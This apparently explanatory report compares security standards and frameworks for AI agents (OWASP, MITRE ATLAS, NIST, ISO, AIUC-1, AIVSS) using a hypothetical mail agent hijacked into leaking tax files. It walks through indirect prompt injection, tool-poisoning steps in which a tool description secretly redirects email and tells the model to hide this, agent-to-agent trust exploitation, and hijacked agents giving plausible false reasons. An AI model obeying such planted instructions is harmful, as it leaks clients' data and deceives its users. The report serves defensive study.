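1. At the start of the session, the harness and the Guardian agree on which parts of the standard they both support.
2. The employee asks for a summary, and the model requests the unread mail. The harness passes the request to the Guardian, which allows it.
3. The harness also sends the Guardian the result. The Guardian can record that the session now contains text from an outsider.
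4. The model follows the hidden instruction and requests a message with the tax files attached. The harness holds the request and sends the Guardian the name of the tool, the recipient and the attachments.
5. The Guardian compares these with the firm's policy. It can allow the request, deny it, modify it, ask a person or defer the decision until it has more information.
6. If the Guardian denies the request, the harness gives the model the reason and never contacts the mail server.

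Joch's *Hooks (Instrument)*, the documentation of a product based on OWASP's earlier text, contains sample messages for this exchange. Each denial can identify the policy and its version, so an auditor can see which rule applied. The sample request also includes the agent's stated reason for the action. A Guardian should give this reason little weight, because a hijacked model may generate a plausible one.

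ACS standardises how the harness and the Guardian exchange requests and responses, but leaves the policy to the deployer. The accounting firm would still have to write a rule that distinguishes a reply to a client from a leak, the difficulty that Díaz and colleagues describe. Protection also depends on the supplier, because the Guardian can't rule on an action that the harness doesn't report.

The draft has technical gaps as well. Its log links each entry to the previous one with a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that later tampering shows, but the mandatory core doesn't require a hash of the request's contents. Unless the firm also used the optional audit profile, it might be able to prove that its agent had sent a message but not what was in it. A contributor to the Agent Control Standard warned that two compliant products couldn't work together on a deferred decision until the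 text specifies what happens next. The standard's roadmap leaves until version 3 the changes to MCP itself that would let it support denials and modifications.

Zenity sells security for agents, and so does Pillar Security, a founding contributor. Fogel (2026) explains in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* that Pillar is adopting ACS across its platform, and invites readers to request a demonstration. Still, the standard usefully limits these companies, because its licence lets anyone implement it and a customer whose agents all use the same format could replace one vendor's Guardian with another's fairly easily.

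Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, is a separate text with the same initials. Microsoft describes the specification's core as a portable file that sets out where, when and how software should check an agent's policies. A deployer whose supplier promises "ACS support" should ask which ACS the supplier means.

### AIUC-1, a private standard with audits and insurance

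AIUC-1 applies to agents and, unlike the company frameworks, offers certification. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up publicly announced in July 2025, owns the standard and also offers insurance against agents' failures. The requirements cover six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The rules most relevant to a mail agent limit its access and tool calls, and require outside testing against hostile inputs.

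Before a company gets a certificate, an accredited auditor reviews its policies and technical safeguards, and testers try to make its agent fail. The certificate lasts a year, with further testing each quarter. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so a certificate may still be valid after the edition it was based on has been replaced. A buyer should ask which edition the auditor used.

AIUC's advice is more closely tied to its business than Google's or Amazon's, because the audit helps an insurer decide whether to cover an agent and at what price. An insurer that pays for losses from leaks has good reason to want strict requirements. But AIUC also needs companies to seek certification, and few would if hardly any agent could pass.

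Other companies want to turn general standards into requirements an assessor can check. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation to write specifications that connect texts such as ISO's to practical assessments. AIUC-1 already requires testers to attack the agent itself, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not, and this matters to the accounting firm. But the agent's seller is usually the one seeking the certificate, so the testers would not have seen the firm's own settings, including the one that gives the mail agent access to every file on the shared drive.

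## How long each process takes to respond to a new attack

OWASP covered each of two well-known attacks within eight months of disclosure, while ISO took 44 months to cover the older one. The gap is much smaller for controls that software can enforce, because OWASP adopted a standard for them in September 2026, a month before ISO published its guidance.

### Two attacks and their starting dates

Before 2023, researchers mostly assumed that prompt injections came from the person typing to the model. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could carry one out by planting instructions in material the model would retrieve. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page open in a user's browser, followed instructions on the page that the user couldn't see. Greshake and colleagues also anticipated attacks like the one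 on the accounting firm's mail agent.

The second attack is tool poisoning, which the security company Invariant Labs disclosed in its *MCP Security Notification* on 1 April 2025. The harness gives the model the full description of every MCP tool, while the user often sees only a short version. Invariant tested the attack on the coding agent Cursor.

1. The testers connected the agent to a trusted server that could send email and to a malicious server that offered a tool for adding numbers.
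2. In the adding tool's description, they wrote that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons, and that the model should not mention this.
3. The harness put both servers' descriptions into the model's input.
4. The user asked the agent to email someone, and the agent sent the message to the testers' address.

The attack did not require the adding tool to run. MCP's token rules of June 2025 would not have helped, because the agent was using the real mail tool with a valid token. A malicious calendar add-on could make the accounting firm's agent misdirect client mail in the same way.

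### Months to the first mention

The table shows the time from the month an attack was disclosed to the month each source first covered it. An empty cell means no finished text from that source mentions the attack.

| First mention by | Indirect prompt injection, disclosed February 2023 | Tool poisoning, disclosed April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor | February 2023 (0 months) | April 2025 (0 months) |
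| OWASP | August 2023 (6 months) | December 2025 (8 months) |
| MITRE ATLAS | October 2023 (8 months) | January 2026 (9 months) |
| NIST's taxonomy | January 2024 (11 months) | |
| ISO | October 2026 (44 months) | |

The vendors' response times of zero are weak evidence of how fast the sellers of vulnerable products react. The count starts when an attack is published, and a security company was involved in both publications. Invariant sells security tools, and Greshake and Endres worked at the security company sequire technology. Microsoft had publicly acknowledged indirect injection by November 2023, when it helped MITRE add attacks on language models to ATLAS.

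OWASP's response times are upper limits, since it may have addressed each attack in earlier documents. The six months for indirect injection are counted to version 1.0 of the LLM Top 10, which OWASP (2023) dates to 1 August and which names the attack in its first entry. A preview, version 0.5, was already out by then. The eight months for tool poisoning are counted to the Agentic Top 10, whose supply-chain entry covers poisoned MCP components, but Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention an OWASP cheat sheet on MCP from earlier that year.

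Which cells are empty depends on how specific a mention has to be. Counting a mention of prompt injection as coverage of tool poisoning seems too generous, because an engineer who has read about hostile emails would not necessarily think to check the description of a calendar tool. Invariant does call tool poisoning "a specialized form of indirect prompt injections". By that definition, ISO/IEC 27090 covers it under prompt injection, and OWASP covered it 20 months before anyone disclosed it.

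Two famous attacks are also a very small sample. Less prominent ones probably take longer to reach any of these documents.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue that grew out of Microsoft's work with MITRE, sorts attacks on AI systems into 16 tactics, or immediate aims, such as gaining access or stealing data. Each tactic has techniques for achieving it, and each technique has a number, a creation date and a maturity level (feasible, demonstrated or realized). ATLAS also contains mitigations and case studies.

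MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) can list an attack before criminals are known to have used it. Its entry for indirect prompt injection dates from 25 October 2023, and the July 2026 version still lists the technique as only "demonstrated". MITRE (2023) announced the update twelve days after the entry's date, with a case study in which a malicious website, read through a ChatGPT plugin, took over a chat and stole its history.

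ATLAS took much longer to cover what a hijacked agent does next. In September 2025 it gained an entry on stealing data through an agent's own tools, for example by having the agent send an ordinary-looking email. This is the last step of the attack on the accounting firm, and Greshake and colleagues had described the technique 31 months earlier. MITRE wrote some of its agent entries with the vendor Zenity, which counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques from their first joint release.

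The project has since sped up. It now publishes updates monthly and has produced its first rapid-response report on an emerging threat, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). Banks, security companies and other members of a MITRE research centre helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. In February, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and identified the techniques that attackers most depend on.

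### New lists are fast, new editions are not

OWASP was fast in these two cases largely because it started new lists. Steve Wilson wrote the first draft of the LLM list alone over a weekend in spring 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means*. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Wilson says he summarised research papers with ChatGPT, then had it draft a top ten in the style of OWASP's list for web applications. OWASP (2023) released version 0.5 five weeks after announcing the project.

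Revising the list has taken longer. Its main editions came out in August 2023, November 2024 and August 2026, 15 and 21 months apart. For an attack disclosed at a random point in those three years, the average wait for the next edition would have been about nine months, even if drafting took no time.

NIST has revised its taxonomy at much the same pace. It followed the January 2024 edition with one finalized on 24 March 2025, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025). Invariant disclosed tool poisoning eight days later. The next edition is still a draft, so any final NIST entry on tool poisoning will come at least 20 months after the disclosure. If Invariant had published a few months earlier, NIST might have covered the attack before OWASP did.

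ATLAS releases updates monthly, which has mostly removed long waits caused by unlucky timing. A finished entry waits about two weeks on average for the next release, but someone has to write it first.

### Naming, advising and testing

The table shows only when each source named an attack. A deployer also needs advice on what to do about it and, eventually, a way to test whether the advice has worked, such as a tool that an engineer runs against the agent or a requirement precise enough for an auditor to check. The name, the advice and the test become available at very different times after an attack is disclosed.

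Advice on defending against an attack sometimes comes out at the same time as the attack's name. Invariant published three recommendations along with the attack: show users the full tool descriptions, fix the version of each tool so that nobody can change it unnoticed, and control how data passes between servers. Paganini (2023) reported in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!* that OWASP's first list included recommendations for making applications more secure. But Greshake and colleagues wrote that effective mitigations were lacking, so there was little good advice to give at the time.

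In March 2025, ATLAS created what seems to be its first mitigation written specifically for generative models, 17 months after its entry on indirect injection. The mitigation covers filters and checks around a model. NIST has not published a draft overlay for agents, 46 months after Greshake and colleagues' paper.

The people who found the attacks released the first tests for them. Greshake and colleagues published their code and prompts, so an engineer could immediately try the attacks on another application. Invariant Labs released a scanner for tool poisoning ten days after disclosing the attack, and described it in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025).

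Public bodies followed much later. NIST's agent-hijacking tests appeared in January 2025, 23 months after the paper on indirect injection. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter described scripts that simulate prompt injection against a company's chatbot, but MITRE had not yet released them publicly. ISO/IEC 27090 is only guidance, so it contains no requirements for auditors to test.

The Agent Control Standard came to OWASP 43 months after the paper. An engineer can check whether an agent supports the standard's hooks and actually stops a denied request. OWASP had some testable material before then, including an earlier draft with a similar design and FinBot, a practice system for attack and defence. But OWASP's lists came well before its enforceable controls, and much of the later work on those controls took place outside OWASP.

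Response time also depends on the attack. Wilson explained in an interview carried by Malware News that SQL injection has a yes-or-no test, which is whether the database accepts untrusted text. Every language model accepts untrusted text, so a test has to measure how vulnerable the model is, and in what ways. This makes a convincing test for indirect injection hard for anyone to write. Part of tool poisoning is easier to test for, because a program can easily tell whether a tool's description has changed since the user approved it. This may help explain how a small company could release a scanner in ten days.

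Community lists name new attacks quickly and usually give some advice right away. To get a test, the accounting firm would have done better to follow the researchers and vendors who found the attacks.

### The case for slow standards

A slow revision process can keep a document's wording the same for years, which matters to people who sign contracts or carry out audits. Suppose the accounting firm had signed a three-year contract in 2023 that required its software supplier to protect against "OWASP LLM07". That code meant insecure plugin design in the 2023 list, system prompt leakage in the 2025 edition, and misinformation in the 2026 edition. OWASP adds the year to each code to prevent this confusion, but the contract's drafters would have to know to include it.

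OWASP has also removed or redefined early entries. The 2025 edition dropped model theft, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes, and no longer gave insecure plugin design its own entry. About two months after the first version of the list, the volunteers had dealt with 35 suggestions, simplified the definitions and clarified how related risks differed, according to OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023).

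In 2026 OWASP widened its category "system prompt leakage" and renamed it "hidden context exposure". The old category covered a model's standing instructions, and the new one adds tool descriptions and other hidden text. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers to assume outsiders could discover all of this text. If a supplier had promised the accounting firm in 2025 to prevent system prompt leakage, and an outsider then extracted the mail agent's list of tools, the supplier and the firm could reasonably disagree about whether this broke the promise.

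ATLAS has changed faster still. MITRE's entry *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, created in March 2026, originally described attackers compromising harmless tools that an agent already used. Read literally, this left out Invariant's adding tool, which was malicious from the start. The July version of ATLAS includes such tools and has separate sub-entries for poisoned descriptions, poisoned code and poisoned results. It also drops the number AML.T0104, which belonged to an earlier entry, *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, and puts nearly the same text under another number, so an audit report that cited AML.T0104 would already need a footnote to explain the change.

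These changes mostly widened, merged or renamed entries, and few look like reversals. OWASP did not decide that leaked instructions were harmless, and MITRE did not withdraw its entry on tool poisoning. A deployer that had acted on the older text would therefore rarely have wasted its money. The evidence supports the argument for stable wording much better than the argument that slow bodies avoid mistakes.

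Early advice can also be incomplete, and a standard that adopts it too soon may preserve the gap. Invariant suggested, among other things, checking a hash of each tool's description. This detects changes to the description, but not changes to the code alone. In MITRE's example, a poisoned mail tool sends the message correctly but adds the attacker as a hidden recipient. Pinning the tool to a specific version would help if the firm had installed it on its own computers, but the operator of a remote service can change the code without the firm noticing.

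ISO27001security criticises ISO's pace but argues that ISO's best standards become "platforms anchored on bedrock" and stabilise markets. ISO drops weak material too, but it does much of the rewording before publication. The scope of ISO/IEC 27090 changed while it was still a draft, when few contracts would have referred to it. A slow process does not guarantee stable names, however. NIST has changed the title of its overlay project and the numbering of its taxonomy before finishing any overlays.

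Documents that are revised slowly cover new attacks best when their wording is general. SP 800-53 required least privilege long before February 2023, in terms broad enough that following it would have kept the accounting firm's agent out of the tax files. But the firm would have needed a reason to consider a mail assistant a security risk, and in 2023 it was more likely to find that reason in OWASP's list than in any ISO publication.

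## How much technical detail each gives an engineer

The Agentic Top 10, NIST's publications, ISO/IEC 27090 and guidance from Amazon's staff give engineers useful advice on what to build to stop an agent from misusing its tools. They offer much less help with testing, and none sets a numerical pass mark. A study that scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats ranked OWASP's agentic material first, with 65.3% coverage, but most of that coverage was indirect.

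### Tool misuse in four sets of guidance

An agent misuses a tool when it does harm with a tool it is allowed to use. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* gives an example similar to the accounting firm's, in which an attacker tricks an invoice-processing agent into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider. The firm can't remove the mail tool, because it wants the agent to answer clients.

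The vendor framework in this comparison is SHIELD, a set of defences by Narajala and Narayan of AWS. The comparison uses the description of SHIELD in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026).

| Guidance | What to build | How to test it | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Top 10 | Narrow permissions, input validation, limits on autonomy, human oversight | Left to the reader or a vendor | No threshold |
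| NIST | Least privilege and audit records for any system; defences against injection | Hijacking tests from 2025, but no overlay for agents | An assessor judges whether access fits the task |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | About a page of advice on prompt injection | Advice on detecting attacks | No requirements to pass |
| SHIELD | Gateways, separated networks, a policy engine, temporary credentials | No procedure described | No threshold described |

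TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the list's principle of "least agency", giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. An engineer would probably turn to a vendor to check whether an agent meets this principle. LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10* restates the list as 10 risks and 41 controls and links them to evaluations.

OWASP's separate manual for its vulnerability scoring system has a much longer entry on tool misuse. OWASP divides the problem into how an agent selects tools, how it uses them and how people oversee it. One risk is tool squatting, in which an attacker registers a malicious tool under a name that resembles a legitimate tool's. Another is a stop command that the agent can ignore because the command doesn't work independently of the agent. In the introduction, OWASP promises mitigation strategies for each risk, but the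 entry on tool misuse has no section on them. Engineers have to work out the safeguards themselves from listed weaknesses such as "Lack of Authoritative Inventory".

Until NIST drafts its overlay for agents, engineers can apply the general rule of least privilege. That rule doesn't solve the problem here, because an agent that answers clients by email needs permission to send it.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks is more specific about defending the model. According to Nguyen and colleagues, its advice includes spotlighting, which marks outside text so the model can tell it apart from instructions. They cite Microsoft experiments in which one form of spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. This is a good reason to try spotlighting, but the firm can't assume that its own agent would do as well against different attacks.

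SHIELD comes closest to listing the tools an engineer needs. It recommends gateways that inspect traffic, separate networks for different components, and credentials that the agent receives only when it needs them. It also names Open Policy Agent, a program that checks requests against written rules. An engineer could install it today but would still have to write the rules. Google's example of blocking purchases over $500 is easier to test than anything in the table, because an engineer can attempt a $501 purchase and check that it is blocked.

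### What a usable test would contain

Suppose the accounting firm's mail server blocks any file from the tax folder unless an employee has approved the recipient. The engineer can test this without the model by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to send a tax file to an unapproved address. The server should block every attempt, so a single delivery would reveal a fault in the rule or the software that the engineer could fix.

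A test of the model's own resistance doesn't give such a clear result. Suppose the engineer sends 100 hostile emails and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate could still be about 3%, because an attack with that rate has a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row. At that rate, an outsider who sent another 100 emails would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A useful standard would therefore have to specify the attacks, the number of attempts and the highest acceptable success rate.

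Even the test of the mail server would cover only part of the risk, because the agent might send one client's tax return to another client whose address an employee had already approved. The engineer would have to test that case separately, and the rule as written would fail the test.

### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

Nguyen and colleagues wrote their study at Crew Scaler, a small US organisation, as a reply to NIST's request for information. They call it the first empirical comparison of security frameworks for multi-agent systems, in which several agents share work, memory or permissions. They worked in four steps:

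1. They compiled a technical description of such systems, 86 chapters long.
2. They had a generative AI model look for threats in each part of the description. It produced about 1,700 candidates, which a professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed.
3. They organised the threats into 193 main items in nine categories.
4. They gave each framework a score from 1 to 3 on every item.

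A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 means a direct and specific mitigation. Coverage is the share of items on which a framework scores at least 2. It measures what the framework's text contains, and nobody tested whether following that text stops an attack.

| Framework | Coverage | Share of items scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic material | 65.3% | 14.5% |
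| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| SHIELD and its companion list of threats | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its taxonomy of attacks, scored together, covered 48.7% of the threats, and Google's framework covered 44.0%. The study included no ISO standard. OWASP covered 65.3%, or 126 threats, but gave direct and specific guidance on only 28 of them.

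OWASP had the highest average of any framework on the 21 items about agents and their tools, but that average was only 2.00, or "moderate, indirect coverage". This fits the comparison above, where OWASP's advice is sound but general and leaves the engineer to work out the settings.

The ranking deserves less confidence than its three-decimal averages suggest. In describing their method, Nguyen and colleagues mention no independent raters and report no check of whether two people would give the same scores. First place can also depend on a single point. On the 109 items about running a system, the Defense Department's toolkit averages 1.651 and OWASP 1.642, a difference of one point on one item.

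The choice of threats also lowers NIST's score, because the list leaves out the main subject of NIST's publications. Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to explain how each threat differed from the risks of single, stateless AI systems, partly to avoid repeating what those publications already covered. The comparison suggests that NIST's older texts have gaps on multi-agent systems, but it can't show that OWASP gives better advice on AI security in general.

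Each item also counts equally, however likely attackers are to use it. Injection has seven items, under 4% of the total, while unpredictable model behaviour has 34. One of the five items that no framework covers is a leftover category called "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which would be hard for any framework to address. For the accounting firm's single mail agent, the seven injection items probably matter more than most of the others. OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and the Defense Department's toolkit tie for first on the injection items, averaging 2.14.

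The abstract says no framework covers more than half of any category. This can't be right if coverage has the same meaning throughout, because a framework that covered at most half of every category couldn't reach 65.3% overall. Nguyen and colleagues may have meant that most frameworks do poorly in every category, which their averages support.

The Defense Department's toolkit is worth consulting for testing because it requires specific programs at set stages of development, including Garak, which probes language models for weaknesses. An engineer can run such a program before and after a change and compare the results, which is hard to do with a general recommendation to monitor the agent.

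### What the OWASP crosswalk shows

A crosswalk is a table that links the entries in one document to related entries in others. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published on 1 September 2026, links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act and texts from NIST, ISO and MITRE. A firm that already follows one of these frameworks can use the crosswalk to find which controls may need to change for an agent.

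A simplified row for tool misuse could look like this. It is an illustration and not a copy of OWASP's own row.

| OWASP risk | MITRE ATLAS | NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation | Stealing data through an agent's tools | PR.AA-05: manage and enforce access permissions, using least privilege | A.8.2: restrict and manage privileged access rights |

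Each link is reasonable. MITRE's entry describes the attack, and the other two describe controls that bear on it. But the accounting firm could satisfy both controls and still lose its files:

1. The firm writes a policy that gives the mail agent permission to read client files and send mail, because it needs both to answer clients.
2. A manager approves these permissions and reviews them every quarter.
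3. An auditor confirms that the agent has only the permissions in the policy.
4. The hostile email arrives, and the agent uses those permissions to send the tax files to an outsider.

The row would be correct throughout, since it only lists access control as relevant to tool misuse. To show that a control stops the attack, someone would have to run the attack with and without it and compare the results. The outcome would also depend on how the control is configured. Limiting attachments to approved recipients might stop the email, but limiting which folders the agent can read might not.

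An earlier version of the project's introduction, from April, is copied in pkgstats' *genai security crosswalk*. It has a table of 20 frameworks and three OWASP lists, and all 60 cells have a tick, including those for payment-card and industrial-control standards. The ticks show that someone has written a mapping, but they don't help an engineer choose between frameworks.

The project's tool also calculates a user's coverage from the frameworks the user claims to implement, according to pkgstats. If the accounting firm selected ISO/IEC 27001, its coverage would rise without anyone looking at the mail agent. The coverage figure is useful for planning, but the firm shouldn't present it to a client as evidence of security.

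### Scoring severity with AIVSS

OWASP's scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, AIVSS, is meant to show which weaknesses an organisation should fix first. Huang dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and adds an amount for the agent's abilities:

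uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

OWASP defines the other terms as follows:

- F is the sum of ten ratings of the agent, each 0, 0.5 or 1. They cover autonomy, tools, control through ordinary language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, contact with other agents, and self-modification.
- T is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical.
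- M is 1.00 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an agent that can reach internal code-generation tools. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4, and the ratings add up to 9.0. The attack has been demonstrated, and there are no effective mitigations. The uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.52, which raises the score from 9.4 to 9.9.

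The accounting firm's case shows how much the result depends on the last term. Suppose the flaw has a CVSS score of 7.0 and the agent's ratings add up to 5.0, including 1.0 for autonomy because it sends mail without approval. With T at 0.97 and no mitigation, the score is 8.5. If the firm then requires an employee to approve each message, the autonomy rating falls to 0 and the score falls to 8.2. If the assessor instead keeps the autonomy rating at 1.0 and counts the approval step as a strong mitigation, the score falls to 5.7.

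The second assessor would need good evidence, because Microsoft's testers often got past human approval. OWASP reserves the strong rating for mitigations that are validated and consistently enforceable, but its definition doesn't specify a test.

The mitigation rating can decide the severity band by itself. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical, and those from 7.0 to 8.9 are high. Strong mitigation multiplies a flaw's score by 0.67, the lowest value of M. This reduces even a 10 to 6.7, so such a flaw cannot rank above medium. A flaw with partial mitigation cannot be critical. OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional figure that its contributors agreed on, and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well mitigations work.

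The uplift also narrows the range of scores. In OWASP's ten examples, the CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and three are critical, while the final scores range from 7.1 to 10.0 and seven are critical. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores in the same band as equal, so an engineer would still have to decide which of those seven to fix first.

OWASP also warns against averaging the scores, because going from 5 to 6 doesn't add the same amount of risk as going from 9 to 10. That is good advice, but the formula itself has the same problem, because it adds up ten ratings and nobody has shown that moving from partial to full autonomy adds as much risk as moving from partial to full memory.

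The ten ratings are probably more useful than the total because, to assign them, the engineer has to ask whether the agent can act without a person's agreement, how much its tools can change, and whether it keeps memories between sessions. When a minor flaw has a large uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent, because repairing the flaw would do little to reduce the risk. In OWASP's example of an attacker who gradually shifts an assistant's goals, the flaw scores only 2.1 before the uplift and 7.1 after it.

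### Whether ten categories hide too much

Ten broad categories arguably leave out much of what goes wrong when agents work together. Suppose the accounting firm splits its mail agent in two, so that only one agent can read outside mail and only the other can open files. The hostile email gets the first agent to ask the second for the latest tax documents. The second agent complies because the request comes from another of the firm's agents, and the first sends the files to the outsider.

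ASI07, the entry on insecure communication between agents, is mainly about forged messages. But a malicious command can also arrive in a genuine message from another agent, and checking the sender's identity wouldn't stop it. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study, *The Dark Side of LLMs*, which found that some models refuse a malicious command from a person but obey the same command from another agent. They report its success rates as 41.2% for direct prompt injection and 82.4% for attacks that exploit trust between agents. An engineer who read ASI07 and added digital signatures could easily miss attacks of this second kind.

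More detailed guidance can have similar gaps. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) compares threats from research with OWASP's specialised guide to multi-agent systems. The guide omits harm that arises only when individually safe agents coordinate. It also omits the risk that software used to paraphrase messages between agents, so as to suppress secret coordination, may remove context the agents need.

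Some boundaries between the ten categories are also unclear. When M and Goodman drafted the entry on tool misuse, a reviewer asked them to resolve conflicts with the entries on identity and the supply chain. When an attack fits several entries, as the hostile email does, an engineer finds a different first fix in each.

A short list is meant to direct attention. OWASP calls the Agentic Top 10 a "clear starting point" that condenses its wider guidance. It also has a longer guide with a taxonomy of threats, mitigation strategies and example threat models. Nguyen and colleagues' list of 193 threats would be a poor introduction for a small firm with one mail agent, because many of the items concern shared computing clusters or planning methods that the firm doesn't use.

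This reply is convincing if people treat the list as a starting point, but some of its users have reason to present it as more than that. Palo Alto Networks advertises "mitigation coverage across all 10" risks, and a buyer could conclude that nothing important is missing. For a single mail agent, the ten entries cover most of what an engineer should look at first. Once the firm has two agents, the engineer should also write down what each can ask the other to do, and test whether a hostile email to one can get files from the other.

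## Who can bend each process to their own interest

NIST published a random number generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied and probably weakened on purpose, and took about eight years to withdraw it. None of the other processes has such a clear case of capture. OWASP came closest in 2017, when a draft of its web security list included an entry that suited one company's product, but OWASP dropped the entry before the final version. Large companies have many opportunities to influence the text of the standards that a European committee writes for the AI Act, but the best-documented attempt failed.

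### The 2017 dispute over OWASP's web list

OWASP's original Top 10, first published in 2003, ranks risks in web applications. In April 2017 the volunteers released a draft of a new edition in which the seventh entry, A7, "Insufficient Attack Protection", was new. An application had this weakness if it could not detect and respond to attacks. According to Infosec Institute's *OWASP top 10 A7*, the entry referred directly to two types of product: web application firewalls, which filter traffic before it reaches an application, and runtime application self-protection (RASP), which blocks attacks from inside the running application.

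Contrast Security sold runtime application self-protection (RASP). Its founder, Jeff Williams, had created the OWASP Top 10 and chaired OWASP for nine years, and he was still involved in the list. Infosec Institute reports that Contrast was apparently alone in pushing for the entry. The entry would have given companies that followed the list a new reason to buy products like Contrast's.

In *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10*, Williams replied that the draft was only a proposal and that anyone could comment until 30 June. He wrote that the project chose most entries from data but had always asked experts for a few that would get the industry ahead of a problem. Critics had made similar accusations in 2013, when the project added the use of software libraries with known flaws. He also argued that Contrast gained far more from established entries such as SQL injection,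 and that more than 20 vendors sold RASP.

Many vendors sold such a product, so Contrast would have had to share any gain, but that doesn't show that lacking one was among the ten biggest risks. If experts can add an entry with little data behind it, their employers' interests matter more.

Some people who liked the entry had nothing to sell. The security blogger raesene (2017), in *OWASP Top 10 A7 Thoughts*, pointed out that most applications already protect themselves in some way, for example by locking an account after several wrong passwords. He didn't read A7 as requiring anyone to buy a firewall or RASP, though he thought the wording might need clarifying.

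Others objected on technical grounds. Security Innovation's *OWASP Top Ten for 2017* argues that existing entries already covered the examples given for A7. A login page that allows unlimited guesses belonged under A2 or A5, and a missing patch under A9. The obvious way to satisfy A7 was to buy equipment that sits outside the application, and the list was not supposed to cover such equipment.

Waratek was the most persuasive critic because it sold RASP itself and could have expected to benefit from A7, though it may also have enjoyed criticising a competitor. It asked OWASP to remove A7, arguing that the lack of a product is not a vulnerability and that even the appearance of a conflict of interest would damage the list. It said vendors should supply data and insight but should not lead the work when they appear to benefit.

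In the final list, OWASP (2017) put cross-site scripting, a long-established type of attack, at A7 and included no entry on attack protection. A new entry on insufficient logging and monitoring seems to keep part of the idea, since a firm needs logs to notice an attack.

Williams had a conflict of interest, but this doesn't show bad faith. He said he had been teaching the idea for at least 15 years, so he may well have supported it whatever his company sold. The safeguard was a public draft, which people who knew the market could read before it became final.

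### Sponsors and leaders of the GenAI Security Project

The project behind OWASP's two AI lists has closer commercial ties. It launched a sponsorship programme in November 2024 with eleven companies, according to OWASP (2024), including Palo Alto Networks, Snyk and Lakera. OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment* page gives these annual prices:

| Level | More than 1,000 employees | Up to 1,000 employees | Start-up with less than $30 million in venture funding |
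|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | $35,000 | $25,000 | $22,500 |
| Silver | $15,000 | $10,000 | $7,500 |

In return, a sponsor gets its logo on the website and in every document the project produces, joint webinars, discounts on event sponsorship, and badges for its own marketing. OWASP promises on its *Become A Sponsor* page that sponsorship does not affect governance, and the listed benefits do not include a vote or any say over the text.

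Staff time probably matters more than the fee. A company that lets an engineer work on a list for several months spends more than $35,000, and the engineer gets to propose wording. Some companies contribute both money and people. In an OWASP release (2026), NeuralTrust's chief executive says the company both sponsors and contributes to the agentic list, and the chief architect of Straiker, another sponsor, calls himself an active contributor. Fujitsu contributes to OWASP's guidelines and uses the project's work to develop its own scanning products.

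Several leaders also work for security companies. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list and sits on the project's board, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam. Rock Lambros, who led the 2026 edition with Wilson, and Michael Bargury, who helped review the Agentic Top 10, both work for Zenity.

When OWASP announced the new LLM list, Bargury said that excessive agency's third-place ranking "tells enterprises where to start". He recommended limiting what a fooled agent can reach, which is close to what Zenity sells. But the Australian Signals Directorate and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre give much the same advice and sell nothing, so the advice's usefulness to Zenity is not evidence of capture.

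An entry that vendors' employees voted for and other practitioners did not would be more suspicious. The incident data, with about 25% of the weight in 2026, is a partial check on this. A breakdown of the votes by type of employer would be a better check.

The project also publishes a directory of security products. In March 2026 it updated a guide that matches vendors and tools to the stages of an AI system's life, and by September it had expanded this into an interactive directory with separate views for agents and for red teaming. OWASP names the risks, lists companies that sell remedies, and takes money from some of those companies. Its list of sponsorship benefits doesn't mention placement in the directory, but the list ends with "And more", so it isn't exhaustive. The accounting firm could use the directory to find suppliers, but it shouldn't treat a listing as a test result.

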